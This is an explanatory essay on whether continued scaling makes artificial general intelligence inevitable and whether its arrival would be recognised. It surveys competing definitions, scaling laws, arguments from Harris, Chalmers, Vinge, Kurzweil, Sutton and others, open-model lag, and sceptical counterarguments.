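# Is AGI inevitable through scaling, and would anyone notice its arrival?

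## What the two claims say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). For years a small research community worked under the name. AGI is now the stated goal of several large companies, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that it might have arrived, or be imminent, with its model GPT-6 Astra.

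People often make two claims about AGI together. One is that continued growth in computing power, data and engineering will produce it even if nobody sets out to build it. The other is that it will come so gradually, or in so scattered a form, that nobody will be able to say when it arrived. Both claims depend on what counts as AGI, and the people who build and study these systems disagree about that.

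### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition measures AGI by economic output, which economists can count, but it doesn't specify which work qualifies or how much of it makes "most". OpenAI has also used different wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

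Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) use a series of levels rather than a single threshold for AGI. *Position* grades systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill) and by generality (how wide a range of non-physical tasks they can do, including learning new skills). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does much better on a few. The group rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging. They also judged that most older definitions of AGI correspond to Competent, while OpenAI's threshold fits Exceptional. A system at the 60th percentile on most tasks would therefore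 be AGI under most of the older definitions but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

Whether a system counts as AGI also depends heavily on whom it has to outperform. The later Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues splits cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and compares systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Most of these adults cannot program, so a system with mediocre programming skills would look impressive next to them but ordinary next to the skilled adults of the 2023 ladder.

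François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC series of puzzle tests, thinks measuring skill is the wrong approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a developer with unlimited training data can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task, and that this skill reveals little about how the system would handle something new. When a person plays chess well, we infer general intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things too. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its chess skill some other way. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Building on this, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as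 efficiently as a human can. Its test puts the system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need.

The same machine can qualify as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. A model trained on nearly everything people have written might do most paid work and still learn a strange new game far more slowly than a child. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes such definitions as three quantities rather than three estimates of one. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It did not hold under the skill-acquisition family,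 and could not be settled under the economic family for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and the systems have since improved a great deal, so the particular results matter less than the fact that they differed.

Some researchers define AGI without a performance requirement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator, for example, can be superhuman but narrow.

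Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use this 69-year gap to show how much of the apparent disagreement about timing comes from which milestone is being forecast.

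### What scaling means

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the model's intelligence comes mostly from prediction, and that the many other techniques in use mainly harness it.

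The error in pretraining is called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The average loss over a large sample of text measures how well the model predicts.

Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, data and model size with broadly the same methods. What made it a strategy is that loss falls in a regular way as these inputs grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with a formula, or scaling law:

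L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable, and no amount of scale reduces it. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the added loss from training it on a finite amount of text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as roughly A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

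If a developer makes a model ten times larger without adding data, the size term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.19, which removes about 54% of it. Chinchilla, the model with which Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the constants above, its size term is about 0.084 and its data term about 0.163. At 700 billion parameters, the size term would fall by 0.045 to 0.038. Another tenfold increase would reduce it by only 0.021 more, and the data term would stay the same. Each step also requires ten times as much computation, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The returns are dependable but diminishing, and a developer who wants to keep getting them needs more text as well as more chips. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla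 supported that conclusion when it beat Gopher, a model four times its size, with the same amount of computation by training on more than four times as much text.

The formula has limits even as a predictor of loss. It describes one training recipe, and a better recipe changes its constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula also extrapolates poorly to training runs much larger than those used to fit it, and does worse as the gap widens. Actual progress therefore may not follow the formula. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

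More important for the claim about AGI, the law predicts error on text, not the ability to write a sound contract or run an experiment. Lower loss has tended to go with greater ability (Chinchilla also outscored Gopher on a wide range of tests), but that is a separate observation, and models with similar loss can differ in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Developers can scale that stage too, along with the computing power a model uses to reason before it answers. Believers and sceptics of scaling can misunderstand each other if they differ on whether this still counts as "broadly the same methods".

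### Possible, conditional and strict

"AGI is possible" is the weakest claim here. It means that some machine could have general ability, even if nobody ever builds one. A crewed landing on Mars is possible in the same sense.

Conditional inevitability is the claim that AGI will come unless something stops progress, so its content depends on what counts as stopping progress. Sarma and colleagues, whose analysis largely assumes that present trends continue, list what might end them: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. A credit crunch or a ban interrupts progress from outside, so if AGI then failed to appear, the claim could still be true. But if money and chips remained available and systems stopped improving short of general ability, the claim would be false. Counting a technical plateau as an exception would make the claim true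 whether or not AGI arrived.

Strict inevitability is the claim that AGI will come whatever people choose to do. It would be false if a single ban succeeded in preventing AGI. Scaling laws aren't enough to defend the claim, because it also requires premises about people, such as that rival states and firms can never restrain one another for long.

A related idea is that AGI does not require a dedicated project, meaning an organised effort whose stated aim is AGI. This idea rests on the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple learning methods yield general intelligence at large enough scale, and on the assumption that ordinary commerce will pay for that scale. It is hard to test because dedicated projects already exist. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "attempt to directly build" AGI, although its newer principles put less weight on that goal, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines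 its mission* (2026). If such a company built AGI, that would not show that AGI would have arrived without a dedicated project.

### Five senses of "unnoticed"

The claim that nobody will notice AGI's arrival is even vaguer. It can mean at least five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The claim that no one would notice AGI's arrival may mean that people have no agreed definition of AGI, so they disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Aguilera Briones expects this dispute to continue however much evidence about capabilities there is, because each definition includes a judgement about which achievements matter.

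The claim that AGI's arrival would go unnoticed may mean that progress will be smooth, with no sudden jump, or discontinuity. Smooth progress would not by itself hide AGI's arrival. If someone had defined a threshold for AGI, people could still identify when a system crossed it.

General ability may instead be spread across many systems, none of which has it alone, forming a "patchwork AGI". An examiner who tests models one at a time would miss it. Burnell and colleagues already find it hard to separate a single model from its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. They recommend testing the whole system, but concede that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Deciding what counts as the whole system would be harder with thousands of agents from different firms.

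Companies may also keep the system to themselves. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, in which a capability first exists, then is widely used, then measurably changes society. They expect the first stage to occur inside the company that developed the capability. In that case, the staff may know the exact date while the public notices nothing, though the public would find out as soon as the company disclosed it.

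Finally, effects may lag behind ability. Productivity gains from electrification in American factories came two to four decades after its adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the gap may be far shorter this time, but some gap is likely. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, a system counts as AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it, whereas a measure of economic output would not reflect it until people use it.

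Several of these are likely to occur at once. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* describes a scenario in which a company declares that it has reached AGI, people argue over whether the system counts, and the world looks much the same the next morning. The argument is fiercer if outsiders cannot use the system.

### How the two claims bear on each other

Neither claim implies the other. AGI could be both inevitable and obvious, if scaling always led to a system whose powers nobody could dispute. It could also be avoidable and hard to recognise. Governments might be able to stop it by limiting computing power, choose not to, and then be unable to say in which year it arrived. The claims are still linked in practice, because a society that wants to stop at the threshold of AGI has to be able to recognise it. The harder that is, the more any attempt to avoid AGI must rely on things officials can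 count, such as chips and electricity. Sarma and colleagues consider such limits crude, because the same amount of computing can produce very different abilities.

The two claims are also in tension. A prediction is useful if it can be proved wrong, but it is almost impossible to disprove that AGI will certainly come if the prediction has no date and the arrival may not be recognisable. If someone objects in 2040 that AGI never came, a defender can reply that it came and nobody noticed. Forecasting platforms have a milder form of this problem. "Reaching AGI" is too vague to settle a bet, so they use a concrete test instead. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the forecast dates too early, because a narrow test is easier to pass.

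How serious the difficulty is depends on why AGI's arrival goes unnoticed. If the system is secret, it can later be revealed. If its effects lag, they eventually appear in the statistics, and historians may then date an arrival that people missed at the time. If people disagree about what counts as AGI, forecasters can agree on a definition in advance, which they need in order to score their forecasts, though others will still use the word differently.

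## The argument that progress leads to AGI even if nobody sets out to build it

The argument that ordinary progress leads to AGI is older than large language models, and its early versions did not depend on any particular method. They started from the observations that brains are physical objects and that people keep improving their machines. Later writers added premises about rivalry, invention and markets to explain why people would not stop. The idea that nobody has to aim at AGI depends on the engineering claim that the best way to make many useful products is to build one general system.

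### Any rate of progress

In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris made three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, as our own brains show. The second is that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, because they need intelligence to cure diseases, understand economies and protect everything else they value. The third is that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Harris argued that if all three are true, we will eventually build general intelligence into our machines "unless we are interrupted", and the machines will then become more intelligent than we are.

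Harris thought it would take a catastrophe to stop improvement permanently. He gave his audience the examples of nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid impact, but did not include a collective decision to stop. He also thought the speed of progress did not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

That last step doesn't follow. Suppose a machine scores 50 on a test where a typical person scores 100. It gains 20 points in the first decade, 10 in the second, 5 in the third, and so on, halving each time. Even if they continue forever, these gains add up to only 40 points, so the machine improves every decade but never passes 90. Shrinking gains can sometimes be enough. If the machine instead gained 20 points divided by the number of the decade (20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on), it would pass 100 in the seventh decade. For Harris's conclusion to follow, the gains must add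 up to more than the distance left, and continued progress alone doesn't guarantee that.

His assumption about the peak implies that scores above 100 are possible, and brains prove that some physical system can reach 100, but neither shows that the machines people are now improving will get there. If one method levels off at 90, engineers have to find another. "We will keep improving our machines" then has to mean "we will keep finding new methods whenever the old ones level off", which is a much bolder prediction.

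Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, disputed a different part of the argument in a 2017 essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI. Harris had placed a chicken, ordinary people and the mathematician John von Neumann along a single line of intelligence. Kelly replied that there are many kinds of thinking and that each animal or machine has its own mixture of them, so they can't be ranked on one scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but we don't conclude that squirrels are more intelligent than we are. A machine might therefore keep improving forever and become less like a human, rather than reaching human abilities and then surpassing them.

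Kelly's argument is a stronger objection to the phrase "smarter than humans" than to the idea of AGI. An examiner can test whether a system matches people on most cognitive tasks by checking each task separately, without a single scale. But Kelly does give another reason to doubt that any kind of progress would be enough to reach AGI, since progress on some tasks need not bring progress on the rest.

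### "Absent defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into a form that shows an opponent exactly what there is to deny:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once they have built it, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. AI+ will in turn lead soon after to AI++, again unless a defeater intervenes.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds that person's intelligence by as much as that person exceeds a mouse's. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Only the prediction that there will be AI concerns AGI, while the other two concern what might follow it.

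Chalmers gave two arguments for that prediction. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. A critic could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too long and complicated to repeat. Chalmers himself noted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

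A defeater, in his sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war that wrecks the technological base or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters concern what people want. People may lose interest in building AI, or they may use legal, financial or military means to prevent others from building it.

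The definition deliberately leaves out a technical plateau, which would mean that people lacked the ability in the first place. Chalmers discusses such failures separately, as structural obstacles, and regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of them. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Even if this continued forever, the total increase would be only about 21%. He answers that small differences in ability can have large effects on what someone designs. Alan Turing was not many times more intelligent than the average person, but he helped produce the computer.

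Chalmers acknowledges that the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart when resources run short. The shortage might be an unfavourable circumstance, or it might show that the ability was never there. If AGI turned out to need more chips and electricity than anyone would pay for, believers in conditional inevitability could say the shortage had interrupted progress, while sceptics could say it had refuted the thesis.

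Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines all three. In it, Chalmers also responds to the doubt, shared by Kelly, that intelligence is one thing, by restating the argument in terms of particular abilities. This version requires one ability that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability (programming is a candidate), and it requires the other abilities people care about to rise along with it. It no longer assumes a single scale of intelligence, but Chalmers treats whether the abilities do rise together as an open question.

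He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the risks of human-level AI would not lead the American government to try to prevent it, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

### Rivalry and successive curves

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had already given a more general version of that answer in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He also thought it might emerge without anyone designing it, if large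 computer networks and their users "woke up" as a single intelligence.

Two rival countries can both end up trying to build AGI even when each would prefer that neither did. Each does better by building whatever its rival does, because it avoids falling behind if the rival builds and gets ahead if the rival doesn't. This holds only if AGI would bring a large, quick advantage and neither country can make its restraint depend on the other's. AGI must also be possible. Rivalry can explain why countries keep trying, but it doesn't show that they will succeed, just as medieval princes competed for alchemists who never made gold.

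Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, gave a reason that Harris had not for expecting new methods when old ones level off. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted human-level AI by about 2030, he wrote that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it approaches its limits. He argued that this levelling off makes people look harder for a replacement, which starts a new curve. He traced five such stages in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each one levelled off or was about to, but computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially.

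Whether successive S-curves add up to exponential growth depends on their heights and the gaps between them. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. If each contributes ten times as much as the last, the running total is 1, 11, 111, 1,111, which is close to exponential. If each contributes the same amount, the total is 1, 2, 3, 4, which is linear. If each contributes half as much as the last, the total is 1, 1.5, 1.75, and so on, never reaching 2, and Harris's argument faces the same problem as before. Kurzweil observed exponential growth in past computing hardware, but a succession of S-curves doesn't guarantee that it will continue, since all three of these histories consist of successive S-curves.

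The record also tracks the cost of computing, not intelligence. Chalmers considered software the bigger bottleneck, so he distrusted extrapolations from hardware. Developments since then have supported Kurzweil more than Chalmers on this point, because the methods that worked convert computing power into ability. The move from pretraining alone to pretraining plus large-scale reinforcement learning also looks like a new curve that started before the old one had flattened.

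### Inventions that several people make at once

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, go further than any of these writers. *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever choices people make, and that bans can delay a technology but not prevent it. This is a claim of strict inevitability, or very close to it. The founders have an interest in it, since the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

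Barnett and colleagues begin with examples of simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and neither knew of the other's work. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom the essay quotes, regarded independent discovery by more than one person as the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues think language models fit this pattern too. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

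These cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. The cases are much weaker evidence that inventions happen without anyone aiming at them. Hall and Héroult were both looking for a way to make cheap aluminium, and Whittle and von Ohain were both trying to build a jet engine. The telephone is a better precedent for AGI without a dedicated project, since Bell and Gray each arrived at it while working on the commercial problem of sending several telegraph messages at once along one wire. Lists of simultaneous inventions also have a selection effect, because they leave out machines that were feasible but that nobody pursued.

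The essay's other historical evidence comes from societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigated farms, gridded cities, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem. These parallels are real, but there are exceptions. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figurines, but nobody there used carts, probably because there were no animals to pull them. The Inca governed an empire using knotted cords instead of writing. What people developed depended on what was useful in their circumstances, and the timing varied enormously. The Spanish arrived with steel and gunpowder, which the Aztecs had not developed. Evidence of this kind could support the claim that AGI will arrive eventually,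 but it is also consistent with a delay of centuries.

The essay's case rests mainly on incentives. In its example, a person using a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. It argues that the same is true of nearly every job, so machines that replace workers will beat machines that assist them, and any nation that refuses them will fall far behind. It does not see the restraint of nuclear power and human cloning as counterexamples, because nuclear power had substitutes and cloning promised no quick advantage.

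That reply narrows the claim to technologies that offer rapid, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages, and somebody has to show that AGI is one of them. Barnett and colleagues also allow that people can choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, so choices do affect when it happens. A delay that governments could keep renewing would be hard to distinguish from prevention. The strict claim holds only if delays are short, and a few precedents, such as the American restrictions on encryption that collapsed within five years in the 1990s, are weak evidence that they would be.

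### Why a company selling products might build a general system

None of these arguments shows that AGI would arrive without anyone aiming at it. Harris and Barnett and colleagues assume that people want very capable machines and keep trying to build them. The no-project argument replaces that desire with smaller ones. It can be put in four steps:

1. Companies want particular tasks automated, such as answering customers or writing code.
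2. General methods that exploit computing power beat methods designed for one task.
3. One model that learns many tasks is better or cheaper than many models that learn one task each.
4. Competition keeps extending the range of tasks until it covers most of what people can do.

Few people would dispute that companies want tasks automated. The claim about general methods comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. With a fixed amount of computation, researchers do best by building in what people know about the task. A few years later they have vastly more, and a method that can use it outperforms the handcrafted one. The lesson is bitter because researchers'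 own insight into a problem ended up mattering so little. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs that encoded expert understanding. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat systems that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

The lesson is about the past, and the economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where it holds. A company that wants to automate the management of a failing hospital has neither the plentiful data nor the clear measure of success that chess and speech recognition offer.

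A general method also need not produce a general system. Deep Blue relied on search, a very general method, but could only play chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. A company that followed only Sutton's lesson could use one method to build a hundred specialised systems. Eric Drexler expects a wide range of specialised AI services to do the work that others assign to a single general agent. To get from general methods to general systems, the argument therefore needs the claim that one broad model beats many narrow ones.

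The scaling hypothesis gives a reason to believe this argument. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, distinguishes a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well at all the tasks. In the weak form, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to reproduce the brain's abilities module by module, and they have to invent each module first, though it may also need enormous scale. The argument needs something close to the strong form, because reproducing the brain piece by piece is a dedicated project.

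Gwern explains why predicting text might be enough for AGI by tracing how a model's prediction error falls as it learns. A model that guesses at random among 256 symbols needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5. Learning to spell brings it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words go together to just under 3. At around 2, the sentences begin to make sense. People score roughly 0.7 on the same task. The improvements get smaller as what the model has to learn gets harder. Learning that Janelle is "she" and not "he" saves less than 0.02 bits per character compared with guessing, although any reader would notice the mistake. The last remaining errors are about who is dead, or what a freezer does to ice cream. A model that removed them all would have to handle causes, motives and arithmetic, because the text depends on them.

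This reasoning did not convince Gwern at first. Perfect prediction may require understanding, but it could also have required more text than exists or a network far too large to build. GPT-3 changed his mind. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained only to predict the next word. Given a few examples in a prompt, it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams without separate training for each task. A company that wanted a translation program and one that wanted a writing assistant could now start with the same model and share the cost of training it, which is the economic reason for building general models. Small specialised models are often cheaper to run, but developers frequently make them from a large general one.

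The argument's remaining step is that competition will extend the range of tasks AI can do. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how AI companies measure what each new model does badly, hear about other weaknesses from customers, collect tasks that expose these weaknesses, and train the next model on them. Developers have fixed most such weaknesses fairly quickly, including early image generators' tendency to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people had thought was permanent. A company could follow this routine for years just to keep its customers, and its product would become steadily more general.

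How far the routine leads depends on the definition of AGI. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work, because that is what customers pay for. It is weaker for Chollet's, since few customers want a machine that learns an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person does. But they might want one that adapts quickly to an unfamiliar office, and it is hard to say how different those abilities are.

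Amodei writes that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that, with suitable data and enough computing power, the technology "can almost be said to emerge spontaneously". He adds that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, and that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". The "almost" is needed because someone has to combine the data and computing power, and Amodei's own company spends heavily on doing so. In the same essay he recommends denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies to slow them by a few years. If that would work, powerful AI emerges only where somebody has assembled the ingredients, and others can hinder that work.

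### How the history went

If the no-project argument is right, we would expect people with no interest in AGI to have produced most of the ingredients, and they did. The deep learning boom is usually dated to 2012, when a graduate student trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two video-game graphics cards that launched at $500 each. Ordinary people wrote the text on the web for their own reasons. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. That same year, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu published an early paper on scaling.

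The decision to combine the ingredients at great scale fits this argument less well. OpenAI was a dedicated project, and it bet on scale when companies with far more money did not. Amodei, who worked there at the time, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecast that the trends would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. He said OpenAI's leaders generally accepted this, but many people inside and outside the company did not.

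Gwern's essay is useful here because he wrote it while events were unfolding. In 2020, he wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked conviction. By one estimate, GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, a trivial sum for Google. Yet 152 days after its announcement, nobody else had come near it, and no other comparable model had even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a tenth of GPT-3's size. Gwern doubted that many organisations would change course, let alone start an arms race. In an October 2025 note, an editor answered "Roughly, yes" to his question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race to train far larger and more varied systems.

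Without OpenAI and other believers in AGI, the race would probably still have happened, but some years later. Conviction matters less as computing gets cheaper. A $5 million experiment needs a funder who believes in it, but a curious engineer can run the same experiment once it costs $50,000. Microsoft's and Baidu's work suggests that others were already moving in the same direction, if more slowly. Nobody can say how long the delay would have been, because by the time scaling was commercially successful, nearly every company that could afford it had adopted AGI as a goal. Even Amazon set up a group with AGI in its name.

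### How soon a rival would catch up

There is better evidence for what would happen if one project disappeared now. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, generally come from different companies than the leading closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the parameters private. The time open models take to match closed ones therefore gives a rough idea of how replaceable the leaders are.

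In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leader at that time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The three-month gap is consistent with several earlier flagship releases, which were two to six months behind when they appeared.

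The gap is somewhat wider on other measures. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate for the period it covers. As Raschka points out, the closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

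A lag of a few months fits Amodei's remark that others would build the technology nearly as fast. But the lag measures how quickly companies can follow, and following is easier than leading because the follower knows that it can be done. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible.

The follower may also learn directly from the leader's product through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of doing this on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). If the accusation is right, the gap is as short as three months partly because Moonshot had a leader to copy. Moonshot had earlier attributed the gains of its previous model, Kimi K3, to original work on architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘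 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, notes that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is some evidence for Moonshot's account, but nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences worked. Borrowing also goes the other way. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers whose products run on Chinese open models.

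If a single leading laboratory shut down tomorrow, the delay would probably be short, because two strong competitors would remain. 佘 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship model after another in September and October 2026 and took turns in the lead. If all the closed-model laboratories stopped together, Moonshot would start about three months behind the point they had publicly reached. It would then have to find out for itself which expensive experiments were worth running, with less money and fewer chips than those laboratories had.

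## The argument that more scale will not produce general intelligence

How quickly a rival could catch up matters only if the leaders are on a path to AGI. Many researchers doubt that they are, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle their disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. The most radical critics hold that no machine will ever be generally intelligent. Others hold that learning human behaviour from data would take an impossible amount of computation, or that current systems lack particular abilities that more scale won't provide.

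### Whether anyone can model a mind

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. A computer can only run algorithms, they say, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can describe such systems only in part, and conclude that no program will reproduce what a human being does, however fast the hardware.

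The formal part of the argument concerns non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake. If everyone starts with $100, a few very lucky players raise the mean to about $265 after 20 rounds, while the typical player has about $35.

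A learning algorithm minimises its average error on a sample of past data. That average is a good guide to its future errors if future situations come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and the environments people live in never meet this condition, because what happens next depends on a history that doesn't repeat. If they are right, no sample is adequate, and excellent performance on past data doesn't guarantee good performance in the future.

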